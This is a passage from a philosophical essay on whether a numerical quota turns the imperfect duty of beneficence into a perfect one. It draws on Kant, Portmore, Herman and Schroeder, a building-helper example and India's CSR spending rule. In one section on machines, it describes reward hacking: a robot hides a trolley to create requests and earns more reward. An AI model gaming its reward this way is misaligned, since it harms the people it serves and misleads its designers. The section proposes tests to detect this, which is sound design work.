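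Helpers can meet a quota in almost any unit by choosing easy cases. A lawyer with 50 hours to fill might advise a museum because that is more pleasant than representing a tenant who faces eviction. The American Bar Association's rule limits this by reserving most of the hours for people of limited means, and the Massachusetts rule, which sets a lower number of hours, leaves less room for other work. Neither rule removes the incentive, since an hour counts the same whether the lawyer spends it on a poor client's simple will or on her eviction. The residents' association could assign some errands by lot, or ask residents to mark requests that other helpers have turned down.

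Worst of all, a helper can create the need they then meet. Residents use a trolley in the lobby to take heavy shopping to the lift. If the helper moves it to the basement, people who used to manage alone will start asking for help. The helper can then fill the log with real errands for grateful people who were all better off before. To catch this, the auditor has to check why people need help, especially if requests rise suddenly after a new helper arrives. The rule should also give helpers no credit for fixing problems they caused.

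Indian companies have comparable opportunities. The rules under the Companies Act don't count money that a company would have spent in the normal course of business, which stops it from relabelling ordinary costs as charity. But *Focus on Private Sector* (2015) warns that companies may drop existing schemes that also benefit them, because those schemes don't count. A training centre that supplied a factory with workers and a town with jobs could lose its funding to a project that does less good but qualifies. In the Columbia brief, an executive likewise complains that boards now discuss whether a project will "count as CSR" more than what the company should do.

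Promotion is harder to exclude. Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies under the law became less likely to advertise than other companies, which is consistent with some of them moving publicity into the CSR budget. For the smaller companies, the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Tantri found that advertising rose among the minority of companies that had given generously before, and the two findings are compatible. A company that had given nothing could replace some advertisements with sponsored good works, while one that had relied on good works for its image could do the reverse.

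The Indian government proposed new exclusions in November 2026. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments To The CSR Framework* (2026) lists one-off events, the financing of government schemes, payments into an organisation's permanent fund, and gifts of a company's own products or services except for disaster relief. A company that gives away its own goods would have to value them at the open market price. Otherwise it could give away unsold stock and overstate its value in its accounts. The ministry invited comments until 11 December 2026.

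One adviser quoted in Business Standard's *MCA seeks to broaden scope of CSR spending* approves of the ban on gifts in kind, because handing out one's own products has often served "more as brand promotion than as social responsibility". He has a point, but the ban also stops a maker of water filters from giving them to a village that needs them. The parliamentary committee had asked the government in August to look into allowing gifts in kind. An auditor could accept such gifts if someone independent confirms that the recipients asked for them.

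The same draft contains two changes that could make gaming easier. Companies could count money they spend on a government internship scheme, and Business Standard notes that some of this could support the company's own interns. The draft would also make impact assessments voluntary. At present, a company whose average obligation is at least 100 million rupees must assess the impact of projects worth 10 million or more. Someone has to examine a project to know whether it helped anyone, because the list of exclusions only limits what a company may count.

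A company can also avoid the quota entirely by keeping its profit just below 50 million rupees, provided its net worth and turnover are small enough. Dharmapala and Khanna found slightly more companies just below that threshold than just above it, but the pattern was too irregular to show that any were doing this on purpose. They suggest that manipulating profits may not be worthwhile, since it is costly and a growing company would soon cross the threshold anyway. A helper who takes the back stairs to avoid meeting residents can escape the duty with much less effort.

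A company could also commit outright fraud by paying a sham charity that secretly returns most of the money. Dharmapala and Khanna think a company would struggle to invent a donation entirely, because the supposed recipient would know that no money had arrived and would probably object. That check fails when the recipient is part of the scheme. The check should work well in the apartment building, where the auditor can ask Ruth whether anybody carried her shopping.

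### Applying the evidence to machines

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Moving the trolley to the basement would be an example, and a robot could come to do it without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose its designers train it by rewarding every day on which the log records help. If the robot happens to move the trolley and more people then ask for help, it will earn more reward. Training will then make the behaviour more common, and the designers may notice only that the robot is busier.

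Machines can game a count in the same ways people do, because those ways depend on the gap between the count and its purpose. The figures from India, however, don't apply to machines. High spenders probably cut their giving because of reputation, paperwork or their managers' feelings, and a robot in a lobby has no investors to impress. The robot's maker does have investors, and might lower the robot's helpfulness to the required minimum to save on batteries and repairs, but the motive would then be the company's.

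How a quota affects the robot depends on where the designers put it. They could leave its existing goals alone and add the quota as a separate check that intervenes only when the log shows less help than the quota requires, much as the software of De Sanctis and colleagues corrects a care robot when it departs from a rule. On days without an intervention, the robot would have no new reason to help less. If they instead trained it with a reward that stopped after two days of help in seven, that reward would give it no incentive to help on a third. A robot controlled by a language model might receive the quota as a written instruction. Such a model has learned from human writing and might treat two days as the proper amount, as some companies may have done with 2 percent. It might also treat the number as a bare minimum, and we can't determine which from data about companies.

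Designers can test the effect of a quota on robots more directly than anyone could with India's largest companies. They can run two copies of the same robot among the same simulated residents, give only one a quota, and compare how many needs each one meets. The comparison should use the residents' needs, because the robot's log would miss the trolley. It should also include residents whom the robot could easily ignore.

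They could test whether the quota makes the robot less willing to help later by removing it after some weeks. If the robot doesn't learn during the trial, it should return to its earlier behaviour as soon as the quota is gone. If it does learn, it might go on helping on exactly two days in seven.

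## Whether a quota turns an imperfect duty into a perfect one

India's law replaced a general expectation that companies should do some good with a figure and a deadline. The tenants' association does the same on a smaller scale when it asks a helper for two days in any seven. Both changes seem to turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one. Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, observes that philosophers commonly assume this is possible, but says it depends on how one draws the distinction between the two kinds of duty.

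The terms have also changed meaning over time. In a note to the accepted manuscript of the same article, *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022), Hope distinguishes at least three versions. Early modern writers on natural law called a duty perfect if human society depended on it, and imperfect if it merely benefited society. Kant used his test for maxims. Modern liberals tend to call a duty perfect if it is important, precise and strict, and imperfect if it is less important, vaguer and more permissive. Society can survive without anyone carrying Ruth's shopping, so on the natural lawyers' version a duty to carry it would stay imperfect however exactly the association specified it.

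### Five criteria

The table applies five common criteria to a standing duty to help on two days in any seven.

| A duty is perfect if | Is the quota perfect? |
|---|---|
| it requires acts and not an end | yes |
| its content is definite | in number and period, but not in recipient |
| it allows no exceptions for inclination | yes, although the helper may decline single requests |
| someone has a right to its performance | only if a promise or contract gives someone that right |
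| others may enforce it | only if a law or contract allows them to |

Many Kantians distinguish perfect duties to act from imperfect duties to have an end, and Portmore does so in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*. The quota requires only acts, and a caretaker who dislikes every resident can meet it for years, so by this criterion it is a perfect duty.

Hope objects that perfect duties involve ends too. Someone who sets out to buy butter is finished once he has bought it, but keeping promises is a standing goal that nobody finishes, just as helping others is. The quota is a standing goal too, because meeting it one week doesn't discharge the next week's duty. This is a fair objection to the usual wording, but we can instead ask whether a person could fulfil the duty without caring about anyone's good, and under the quota she could.

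If a perfect duty is one with definite content, a duty with a quota only partly qualifies. The quota fixes a number and a period but leaves the helper to choose the resident and the errand. How much it leaves open also changes from day to day. On a free day the helper may do anything, but on a forced day when only Omar needs help, they must help Omar. Hope thinks definiteness is always a matter of degree. An imperfect duty can be simple to carry out, such as getting help for a swimmer in a riptide when lifeguards are nearby. A perfect duty can be complicated, such as refraining from murder when you are a new gang member and your fellow members have ordered you to kill a rival. If Hope is right, the quota makes the duty more definite, but the added definiteness can't make it perfect.

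Kant's note that a perfect duty allows no exceptions for inclination gives a clearer answer. A helper who would rather go to a concert than read a letter aloud may do so on a free day, but not on a forced one, when declining would break the quota. The quota as a whole therefore allows no exceptions for inclination, even though the helper can decline most individual requests. If an association let its helpers skip a window whenever they felt like it, they would have a numerical quota but not a perfect duty.

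Philosophers disagree about what the note implies. Galvin infers that imperfect duties allow exceptions for inclination, since otherwise Kant would have had no reason to pick out this feature. The Kant scholar Jens Timmermann replies that Kant denies only that perfect duties allow such exceptions. If neither kind of duty allows them, passing this test doesn't show that the quota is perfect.

Hope argues that nobody can have a right to the performance of an imperfect duty. Sean, Vaughn and Bjorn are on separate rocks as the tide rises, and a rescuer has time to reach only two. If she saves Sean and Vaughn, she has done all that morality requires, so she hasn't wronged Bjorn. Hope assumes that failing to perform a duty always wrongs anyone who has a right to its performance. On that assumption, Bjorn has no right to be rescued, and neither do the other two, who were in the same position.

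The same reasoning applies when Ruth, Omar and Lena each need one errand and the helper owes only two. Whoever misses out can't claim the quota entitled them to help. Even if the helper does nothing all week, none of the three can show that a missing errand was owed to them in particular. But the argument works only if the helper can choose whom to help. Carlos's grandmother had a right to two visits, although she had no right to a visit on any particular day. If the association changed the rule to "visit Ruth on two days in any seven", Hope's argument would no longer rule out a right, though Ruth would still need some basis for one, such as a promise. The association has a right to the work of a caretaker it pays, whichever residents benefit. Hope's example also leaves open whether the residents might hold a right jointly.

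For Grotius, a perfect right included permission to use force. A quota makes breaches easier to detect, but it doesn't give anyone permission to punish them. The Indian companies' duty and the American lawyers' 50 hours both have a number and a yearly window, but only the companies face a penalty. On Kant's view, the lack of a penalty doesn't make a quota imperfect because, as Hope explains, a public authority may enforce only some perfect duties.

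Schroeder objects more generally that neither rights nor enforcement, as ways of distinguishing perfect from imperfect duties, explains latitude. If a person must give exactly 1,000 dollars to Oxfam, she can't choose the amount or the charity, even if Oxfam has no right to the money and nobody may make her pay. A quota mainly changes how much choice the helper has, so the criteria of definite content and of exceptions for inclination are more useful for understanding it.

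### Kant's own test

Hope thinks it is absurd, on Kant's central criterion, to say that an imperfect duty can become a perfect one, because no maxim can be forbidden by both kinds of duty. Perfect duties forbid maxims that nobody can conceive of as a universal law, such as making false promises, while imperfect duties forbid maxims that people can conceive of as a universal law but cannot will, such as refusing to help others.

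The quota forbids a maxim like "I will help on fewer than two days in seven". We can easily conceive of a world in which everyone lived by this maxim, since people would only get less help than they otherwise might. The quota is therefore not a perfect duty by this test.

A duty to help two days a week isn't clearly an imperfect duty either, because people may be able to will a world in which everyone helps only one. In *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, Formosa and Sticker consider the maxim of respecting everyone's rights and helping others once in a lifetime. They see no contradiction in willing that everyone follow it, because people in distress would still have some hope of help, which they wouldn't if everyone refused. One day of help a week leaves far more hope than that. Kant's test for maxims therefore doesn't support a quota of two days, or any other weekly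 number. Formosa and Sticker find a stronger demand in his formula of humanity, which requires people to advance the ends of others as far as they can, but it doesn't set a number either.

The result is different if the helper has signed a contract. A caretaker who accepts the job while intending to ignore the quota makes a false promise, like Kant's borrower, and so violates a perfect duty. But this is a duty to keep a promise, and it would be just as strict if the contract were for washing windows. The caretaker had a duty of beneficence before signing and will still have it after the contract ends. By Kant's test, then, the contract adds a perfect duty without changing the imperfect one.

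### Choosing from a set of acts

Some philosophers would deny that a quota turns an imperfect duty into a perfect one, because they think the imperfect duty was already exact. They take it to be a disjunctive duty, meaning a duty to perform at least one act from a set of two or more. Portmore names Stocker, Brinkmann, Heyd and Hill among those who have argued for this. In Schroeder's illustration, a duty to aid might require giving 1,000 dollars to Oxfam, giving 2,000 to the Red Cross, or spending 50 hours at a food bank. The duty is exact because a person must do one of the three, but she can choose which.

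A quota can be stated as a choice from a set of options. "Help on at least two days this week" means "help on Monday and Tuesday, or on Monday and Wednesday, or …" and so on through the 21 possible pairs of days. Under the sliding rule, the helper has one such duty for every seven-day stretch and must satisfy them all. If the original duty was already a choice from a set, the quota only makes the set explicit, and the duty is as imperfect as before.

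This underestimates what the quota does. A duty to do "some" of the helpful acts available in a lifetime doesn't have the form "at least $k$ of these", because it gives no $k$. Someone who says that the quota only makes the duty explicit must believe that beneficence required a specific number of acts all along, and that this number applied to each week. Ana's summers of daily help would probably satisfy any reasonable lifetime total, but the weekly quota forbids concentrating her help in this way. So the association has chosen a new and smaller set of permitted lives.

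Another problem with the disjunctive view, as Ana's choice of banknotes illustrated, is that nearly every duty turns out to be disjunctive. Schroeder reports that Stocker and George Rainbolt tried to repair the view by counting only certain kinds of options, but that both admit it is hard to explain which kinds. The choice between Oxfam and the Red Cross should count, but not the choice between the left hand and the right. The choice of days under a quota seems closer to the choice of charities, because it affects whether the helper can go to a wedding on Saturday and whether Omar gets his parcel before the weekend. A repaired disjunctive view would therefore probably classify the quota as imperfect. It would then also have to classify Carlos's promise as imperfect, since that too left him to choose the days, even though promises are the standard example of perfect duties.

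Portmore, by contrast, classifies disjunctive duties as perfect in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*. He follows Kant in taking imperfect duties to be duties to have ends, and a disjunctive duty is a duty to perform acts.

Portmore argues that a disjunctive duty can be perfect even though it doesn't require a particular act, because, as Stocker observed, no duty does. Ana must repay Ben, for example, but she doesn't have to hand over the money in one exact way at one exact second. She has to perform some act of the required type. "At least one of this set" is also a type, and so is "at least two days in any seven", so on Portmore's account the quota is a perfect duty.

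Both sides agree about what the quota requires, but their dispute is more than verbal because they disagree about who has fulfilled the duty of beneficence. Suppose two helpers meet the quota every week. One cares about the residents, and the other would stop if the auditor left. Both have fulfilled the duty if it is a duty to perform enough acts from a set, but only the first has if it is a duty to have an end. Portmore applies the second view to Scrooge, who was a selfish miser and so lacked the attitudes that the duty requires.

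The case of people who can't help anyone gives some support to Portmore's side. Schroeder points out that if charity is only a duty to perform acts, it doesn't apply at all to a very poor person who has nothing to give. If it is a duty to have a certain maxim or disposition, we can still ask whether she is ready to help when she gets the chance. He counts this as an attraction of such views, although he ends up rejecting them. He thinks they leave the same problem in another form, since we still have to say which maxim is required and how often we must act on it.

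### A duty to take enough opportunities

If Portmore is right, the quota can't state the imperfect duty precisely, because the quota is a different kind of duty. It might still state precisely something that follows from the imperfect duty. On his account, beneficence consists of an imperfect duty to make helping people in need a life-shaping end and a perfect duty, derived from that end, to act throughout one's life consistently with having it. Acting consistently with that end requires taking a sufficient number of the favourable opportunities to help. He cites Barbara Herman's remark that imperfect duties "impose requirements directly on ends, only indirectly on actions".

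Like a quota, the derived duty requires acts, sets a minimum, and lets the agent choose the occasions. "Two days in any seven" might therefore seem simply to define "sufficient".

To test this, suppose that for someone who has helping as a life-shaping end, fewer than 1,000 days of help in an adult life are clearly too few, more than 4,000 are clearly enough, and the cases in between are hard to judge. Someone who keeps a quota of two days in any seven for 50 years will help on about 5,200 days, which is enough if the errands are worth counting. But Ana, who helps on 122 days each summer, will help on 6,100 days in the same period while breaching that quota every October. A quota of one day in any 60 permits too little help, since someone could keep it for 50 years and help on only about 300 days.

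Meeting a demanding quota can therefore guarantee that a person takes enough opportunities to fulfil the derived duty. But breaching it doesn't show that she has taken too few, so the quota doesn't define the duty. Portmore's duty depends on the favourable opportunities a person gets, so someone who rarely meets anyone in need owes less, but a quota in days stays the same unless the association excuses days without need.

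More information about the derived duty might not yield a number either. Portmore considers the idea that morality sometimes doesn't specify precisely what counts as pursuing a required end. He also thinks we should avoid concluding that it can be indeterminate whether someone fulfilled her duty. If there is always a definite answer, the quota is an estimate of what the duty requires, with a safety margin; otherwise, it sets a cutoff among cases that have no definite answer.

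It may be better to treat the quota as a policy for pursuing the end. Portmore borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of policies as intentions to do a certain kind of thing on recurring occasions, such as having at most one beer at dinner. Ana could adopt "two days in any seven" as such a policy because she wants to help and knows that she tends to put things off. If she breaks the policy one week, she may still have helping as an end.

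Morality would be much stricter if it required everyone to adopt such a policy. Schroeder calls a duty to have a maxim in the form of a quota implausible, but he doesn't give his reasons. One likely difficulty is that people with the same commitment to others can reasonably organise their lives differently, as Ana and a weekly volunteer do.

### Whether the helper may say "enough"

Omar asks for help with a parcel on Wednesday. The helper has already run errands on Monday and Tuesday and wants to watch a film. Kant scholars disagree about whether beneficence allows the helper to refuse.

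Hill's reading allows the refusal, as long as the helper helps on enough other occasions. Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend the stricter reading, usually called rigorism, on which only another moral consideration could excuse the refusal. As Galvin reports their views, Kleingeld allows a student to study for an exam instead of helping, because developing her talents is also a duty, but the student must stop studying if she can assist an injured hiker. Timmermann holds that other kinds of value count for nothing against moral value. On his view, a donor may choose between two equally effective charities, but she must give the money.

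Both rigorists rely on the sentence that follows Kant's remark about latitude at 6:390 of *The Metaphysics of Morals*. There Kant adds that a wide duty doesn't permit exceptions to the maxim, only the limiting of one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general. If a wide duty permits nothing else, a film isn't a good enough reason to refuse Omar.

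Galvin reads the sentence as a warning that latitude doesn't entitle anyone to abandon the maxim. On this reading, the remark about parents is one example of a person who does less for some people but stays committed to beneficence, and declining an errand for one's own pleasure could be another. The reading is possible, but it doesn't fit well with Kant's word "only". Galvin says in one note that the word is missing from the passage, but in another he quotes the German sentence with the word in it.

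Galvin's other arguments against rigorism are better. If one duty could yield only to another, people would usually have to follow the weightier one, which is hardly a permission. They could still choose how to carry out a duty, but perfect duties allow that too, so latitude would no longer distinguish imperfect duties from perfect ones. Galvin adds that people in rich countries can nearly always help someone or improve themselves, so rigorism would leave them almost no time of their own. In the notes from Kant's lectures, by contrast, Kant speaks of ignoring a case of distress that he had no obligation to relieve.

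Rigorists can point to a draft in which Kant says that a person must do as much as possible under the conditions. Galvin finds this hard to reconcile with his reading, but replies that Kant left the remark out of the published book. Galvin claims only that the balance of the evidence favours latitude, which seems about right.

Formosa and Sticker take a position between the two. They argue that beneficence also covers a person's own permissible ends, because a universal law of benevolence has to include the person who wills it. She isn't obliged to promote those ends, but she may, and may give them priority over other people's. The helper who watches a film therefore doesn't need an exception to the duty. But nobody may be indifferent to others, so everyone must actually help some people on some occasions.

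Hope assumes, without defending it, that imperfect duties contain no permission to stop. On this assumption, a person may stop because other moral demands take precedence, but she can't appeal to the duty alone to say "I've done enough for now, I need do no more", whatever amount she has reached. Hope adds that a follower of Hill could accept the rest of his argument.

A helper who has met a quota can say exactly what Hope rules out. The table compares two refusals to help, both made in order to watch a film. In the second, the helper has put off helping until a forced day, and only Omar needs help.

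| View | May they refuse Omar after helping twice? | May they refuse him on a forced day? |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's reading | yes, if they help on enough other occasions | yes, on the same condition |
| Rigorism | no | no |
| Formosa and Sticker | yes, if they aren't indifferent to others | yes, on the same condition |
| Quota as the whole duty | yes | no |
| Quota as a floor | the quota doesn't settle it | no |

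If the quota is the whole of the duty to help, two days of help are enough by definition, and rigorism is false. The quota would then be even more permissive than Hill's view, because a helper could decline every request from Tuesday evening until the next forced day. For Hill, other people's happiness must stay continually relevant. On the forced day, however, the quota is stricter than Hill's view, because Hill would let them help some other time instead.

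A quota that serves as a floor requires at least two days of help, plus whatever else beneficence requires. It doesn't determine whether the helper must carry Wednesday's parcel, so a rigorist can say that the helper must, a follower of Hill can say that the helper may refuse, and both can accept the same quota. A floor is also compatible with the duty to save a drowning child, which both sides want to keep.

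Each side would still want to qualify the floor. Suppose the helper spends a week nursing a sick parent and helps no one in the building. A rigorist would say that a weightier duty took precedence, so the helper did nothing wrong and the association should excuse such weeks. A follower of Hill may object that beneficence leaves a person free to help no one in a given week, whatever the reason. They could still accept the floor as a convention the association adopts or a promise the helper makes, since people can bind themselves to more than beneficence requires.

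### If the duty belongs to a group

All of these views assume that the duty belongs to the individual helper. Schroeder proposes that groups are the main holders of imperfect duties. Murphy also starts from a common aim, but Schroeder thinks that dividing it completely into individual fair shares misdescribes how group duties work. In his example, Alice, Bob and Carol are a piano trio, and the trio agrees to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to a house that is two-thirds painted. Bob and Carol can't satisfy him by saying that they each did a third, because the trio owes him a painted house however it chooses to divide the work.

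In Schroeder's new explanation of latitude, the group has an exact duty, such as feeding all the victims of a famine, but an individual's share is unclear because the group hasn't decided how to divide the work or what to do when some members default. If only one reasonable plan exists, each member must follow it even without a group decision. For example, when two children are drowning and one of two passers-by walks away, the other has to save both. Famine relief allows many reasonable plans, such as new taxes, incentives to give, or larger gifts from existing donors. Until the group chooses one, there is no fact about exactly how much each person owes.

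Schroeder argues that members' opinions alone don't settle the choice, and draws on work by Philip Pettit and others about group decisions. Three tenants might agree that their building must help its frail residents, but one wants to hire a caretaker, another wants a rota, and the third wants a quota for every household. If they vote on each plan separately, each loses two to one, even though every tenant voted for one of them. To get a plan, they must meet, argue and settle on one.

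On this account, a quota is part of a group's plan. By adopting "two days in any seven", the association gives each helper a definite share of a duty the association already had. The helper loses some latitude, but the duty remains imperfect because the helper still has it as a member of the group. Schroeder leaves open whether imperfect duties must allow latitude, so he could call the quota an exact imperfect duty.

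The plan binds members only if it is reasonable. A quota too small to meet the residents' needs would be ineffective, and one that gave all the work to the poorest tenants would be unfair. Schroeder thinks members should treat an unreasonable plan as if it did not exist, though he admits that people may sometimes have to obey unjust rules. A group also needs a back-up plan. If half the helpers default and the association has no rule for that case, the others' shares become unclear again. Helpers who met the quota may have a clear conscience about their own part, but they still belong to a group that failed the residents. Schroeder suggests that they should press the group to organise itself better.

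He acknowledges that he doesn't show that any group has a duty of beneficence. If another person's need is enough to create a duty for everyone who could meet it, then each individual has that demanding duty too, and a quota from the group can't make it lighter. The proposal works better where a group has caused a hardship or has agreed to relieve it. The tenants' association agreed to help its residents, so its quota can assign real shares.

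No such agreement supports the number Ana chose for helping people in general. On Schroeder's account, she owes at least what every reasonable plan would require of her. If some reasonable plans would require one day a week and others two or three, she definitely owes one day, and whether she owes a second depends on a decision her society hasn't made.

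## What a quota leaves out of the duty

A helper can meet a quota without caring about anybody, and one who cares a great deal can break it, no matter who sets it. Two helpers in the apartment building show this, again with a quota of two days in any seven.

Victor runs one errand every Monday and one every Thursday, so every seven-day stretch contains exactly two days of help. He picks whichever errand is closest to the front door. He does not care about the residents and helps only because he likes having a clean record.

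Nora helps because the residents matter to her. She runs errands on days 1, 3 and 6. On day 7 a close friend across town falls ill, and Nora nurses her until the end of day 10. She is back in the building on days 11 and 12. The rule counts only help given to residents, so the log shows four idle days. Her only breach is in the window from day 4 to day 10, which contains only one day of help.

If beneficence is a duty to have an end and not just to perform acts, Victor hasn't fulfilled it.

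Nora's case shows that a person can have the required end, and act on it, while breaking the quota. The association could respond by excusing her or by counting care for people outside the building. But it can't list every good reason for an absence in advance, and someone would have to judge whether each excuse applied, which the quota was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A rule that governs only conduct

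A defender of the quota can reply that a public rule need only govern conduct. The association exists to get help to the residents, and Ruth gets her shopping however Victor feels about her. An auditor who tried to check his motives would have to ask intrusive questions, and Victor would soon learn to give the expected answers.

In *Obligatory Ends*, the philosopher Barbara Herman (2007) rejects a view that supports this reply, namely that morality limits what people may do for the things they care about but can't tell them what to care about. Still, she allows that public institutions can provide the help that beneficence requires when the people in need are strangers or private charity would be inappropriate. Individuals then meet that part of their duty by contributing a fair share, and a quota is one way to set that share.

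The defender is right about what the association may enforce. It would be strange to discipline Victor for his indifference if no resident was worse off for it. But this shows only that the association shouldn't enforce the rest of the duty of beneficence, not that Victor has fulfilled it. The defender also assumes that everything the quota omits concerns only the helper's state of mind, when much of it affects whom he helps and how well.

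### How an end guides deliberation

Herman's account of ends explains why caring about people changes what a person does. In *Moral Improvisation*, the companion chapter to *Obligatory Ends*, she argues that an end guides our reasoning as well as giving our actions a target. Someone who gets what she wanted but then discovers that it came at a friend's expense may not think she has succeeded.

An end can also guide people when they are pursuing something else. In one of Herman's examples, a person meets a friend for lunch only if she has no other commitment. The condition affects what she does, but it isn't the purpose of the lunch. Similarly, Nora goes to the cinema to see the film, but she would have stayed at home if Omar had needed his medicine. Victor would have gone anyway, but the log records an idle day for both of them.

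For this reason, Herman objects to treating the latitude of imperfect duties as a matter of counting, where anyone who has done something for the duty is free to do no more. In *Moral Improvisation* she says that positive duties make little sense as items on an annual "to do" list, which efficient people finish early and everyone else rushes through in December. She also doesn't think beneficence is like a tithe, because a tithe divides up a regular income and people's needs don't come as an annual appeal. Someone with a weekly quota has a shorter list but still treats helping as a task to finish.

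Herman also imagines a man who meets a dozen people with the same need and helps every second one. No single act is much of a burden, and each is more than he strictly has to do. Yet his pattern seems wrong. If he chooses according to how he feels at the time, his reason for helping depends on his mood as well as on their need. Herman calls him morally capricious. He would still always meet a quota of two in any seven opportunities, since he helps at least three people in every seven.

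Someone following a quota could pass over the person in the worst trouble just because her turn came at the wrong moment, and raising the quota to three in seven wouldn't stop him. If he helps six people while someone with better motives helps only two, that is still better for the extra four.

Herman says there is no particular amount of help we must give. She finds the latitude of an imperfect duty in the reasons a person may give for not acting. People have some say in how the duty figures in their lives. One person might help in her neighbourhood and another through an international relief organisation, and both may do less while their jobs or children demand more of them. The part that helping plays in their lives should change as these demands change. Nora could justify her four days away in these terms, whereas Victor could say only that he had already done his two errands.

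### Judging who needs help most

On Thursday Ruth wants a newspaper, Omar has a parcel to collect, and Lena is too dizzy to walk to the pharmacy. Victor fetches the newspaper because Ruth lives on the first floor. Nora goes to the pharmacy. Victor and Nora each get credit for one day of help.

The association could rank the requests by urgency only if somebody knew the residents well enough. Herman writes that she can offer a supermarket clerk little except money, but she understands her son well enough for her advice and support to shape his life. She concludes that we have much more demanding duties to people whose happiness is bound up with our own. This supports Nora's decision to nurse her friend, who may have nobody else who knows her so well.

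Herman thinks that we can often put our own concerns and those of people close to us first without weighing them against the needs of strangers. One of her reasons is that some goods, such as an education, may be so necessary for acting well that they aren't available to give away. Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, replies that strangers can make the same claim about their own basic needs, so we still have to compare the claims. He proposes to rank them using Kant's distinction, within duties to oneself, between moral health and moral prosperity.

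Wilson seems right that Nora can't avoid the comparison. If her friend had only a cold and a resident had run out of insulin, friendship wouldn't justify staying away. A helper who never made such comparisons could still meet the quota every week.

### Attention between errands

Helping well also requires attention, which Herman (2014) discusses as a duty of due care in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*. This duty has no content of its own. It applies when a person has some other duty, and requires her to watch for foreseeable ways she might fail at that other duty or cause trouble while fulfilling it.

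In her example, someone promises to bring bread to a dinner. He forgets that the bakery closes at six and arrives at half past, but the bakery has changed its hours and is still open. He brings the bread as promised, but he has been negligent. Victor is in the same position if he leaves Ruth's shopping on the floor outside her door, forgetting that she can't bend down, and a neighbour happens to pass and lift it for her.

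Care can't be given a quota the way errands can. Helping someone yesterday may sometimes be a reason not to help today, but Herman finds it inconceivable that being careful yesterday could affect whether a person should be careful today. An association can require three rounds of the building a week, but Victor can make all three while looking at his phone, and Nora can notice on her way out to buy milk that Lena hasn't taken in Wednesday's newspaper.

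Herman illustrates this kind of attention with volunteers who spend a weekend repairing a playground. Their manager has a list of tasks, such as buying materials and assigning jobs. She also has a list of concerns to bear in mind, including the budget, the children's safety and some volunteers' wish to reuse old materials. Herman calls this second list the motive that the manager needs to do her job. The quota belongs on the list of tasks, and a helper guided only by that list will miss whatever it leaves out.

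### The third visit and the sixth

Doing more than one's duty is harder to define than it seems, as Portmore shows with the case of Carlos, who promised to visit his grandmother in hospital at least twice in a week and went only once. The same difficulty applies to Nora, who seems to do more than her duty because she usually helps on more days than the quota requires.

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty requires. On what Portmore considers the standard account, an act is supererogatory if it is optional and there is more moral reason to do it than to do some permissible alternative. Carlos's visit on Tuesday was optional, because he could have gone on two later days instead. It was also better than staying away, since otherwise he wouldn't have gone at all. The account implies that his visit was supererogatory, even though he broke his promise that week.

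Portmore avoids this result by considering whether an act is part of a larger set that the duty requires. One visit only partly fulfils the promise, and a second completes it but does no more than the minimum. Three visits exceed the minimum, as long as Carlos has more moral reason to make three than two.

Sliding windows complicate this slightly, because one errand belongs to several windows. An errand is extra under a sliding quota only if every window that includes it would still have enough help without it. Suppose Nora helps on days 1, 2, 3 and 9. The errand on day 3 is her third in the window from day 1 to day 7, but it isn't extra, because she needs it to reach two days of help in the window from day 2 to day 8. None of Victor's errands is extra in this sense.

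Doing more than a quota requires may not be morally better. In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, Portmore remarks that six visits could be too many, and so morally worse than two. Carlos's grandmother may need to sleep, for example. Six visits would more than satisfy a promise to visit at least twice, but they wouldn't be supererogatory.

Whether more help is better depends on what the help is for. Portmore quotes Herman's distinction between ends of which more is always better and ends, such as friendship, that call for a suitable place in a person's life. Fetching prescriptions is closer to the first kind, since each one is a gain until everyone has their medicine. Keeping someone company is closer to friendship. A lonely resident may enjoy an hour's visit but find five hours exhausting.

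Too much help can also change a relationship for the worse. Herman points out that someone who gives a colleague a new car puts her in an awkward and unequal position whether she accepts it or not. Help with errands can do this on a smaller scale. If Nora did all of Ruth's shopping, Ruth might stop going to the market and lose her independence. The association could add a maximum to the quota, but the right maximum would depend on the resident and might change from week to week.

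Portmore thinks people can also exceed an imperfect duty through their attitudes, if those attitudes are morally better than the minimum needed to have the end the duty requires. So on his view, Nora might have done more than beneficence requires during the fortnight when she broke the quota.

### As a definition, a floor or evidence

The quota could define the whole duty of beneficence or set a minimum within a wider one. It could also be evidence of whether someone has made other people's good one of her ends, in which case missing the quota in one window isn't necessarily wrong.

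| Objection | Definition | Floor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor complies without caring | fails: he has done his whole duty | survives: he may owe more | survives, but a clean record proves little |
| Nora cares but misses a window | fails: she has fallen short in beneficence | survives if the association can excuse her | survives if the observer learns why |
| A child is drowning after the quota is met | fails: the helper may walk on | survives: the wider duty requires a rescue | survives: walking on is evidence too |
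| Helpers game the count | fails if the trick fits the wording | survives: the wider duty forbids the trick | fails unless the observer can detect it |

Someone who believes beneficence consists only of acts could accept what the definition implies about Victor. The case of the drowning child is still a problem for them, because rescuing the child is an act.

A minimum works better than a quota because it leaves room for everything the quota doesn't count. *Moral Improvisation* explains that where morality leaves the amount of help open, people often set a minimum, as with easy rescues and small kindnesses, and may come to regard it as a separate duty. Herman finds it puzzling that two duties, one strict and one open, should have the same content.

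In the apartment building, there is a good reason to have both. The floor protects residents from neglect, including neglect by people like Victor, and the wider duty deals with cases that nobody can foresee when setting a count. The floor can also be strict even for someone who was free not to accept it. Herman observes that nobody has to join a fire brigade, but those who do are obliged to do the work until they choose to leave. A neighbour who volunteers for the association's rota is in much the same position.

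People may treat a floor as if it were the whole duty, as some of the companies that cut their spending toward 2 percent may have done. The association can ask for more, but it can't check most of the wider duty by counting.

### How much one missed window proves

If the quota serves as evidence, an observer has to decide how much missing it should change their opinion of the helper. Portmore, following Hill, holds that someone with ordinary opportunities who does little or nothing for others shows that she never really adopted their happiness as an end. Missing the quota in a single window is much weaker evidence that a helper never adopted that end.

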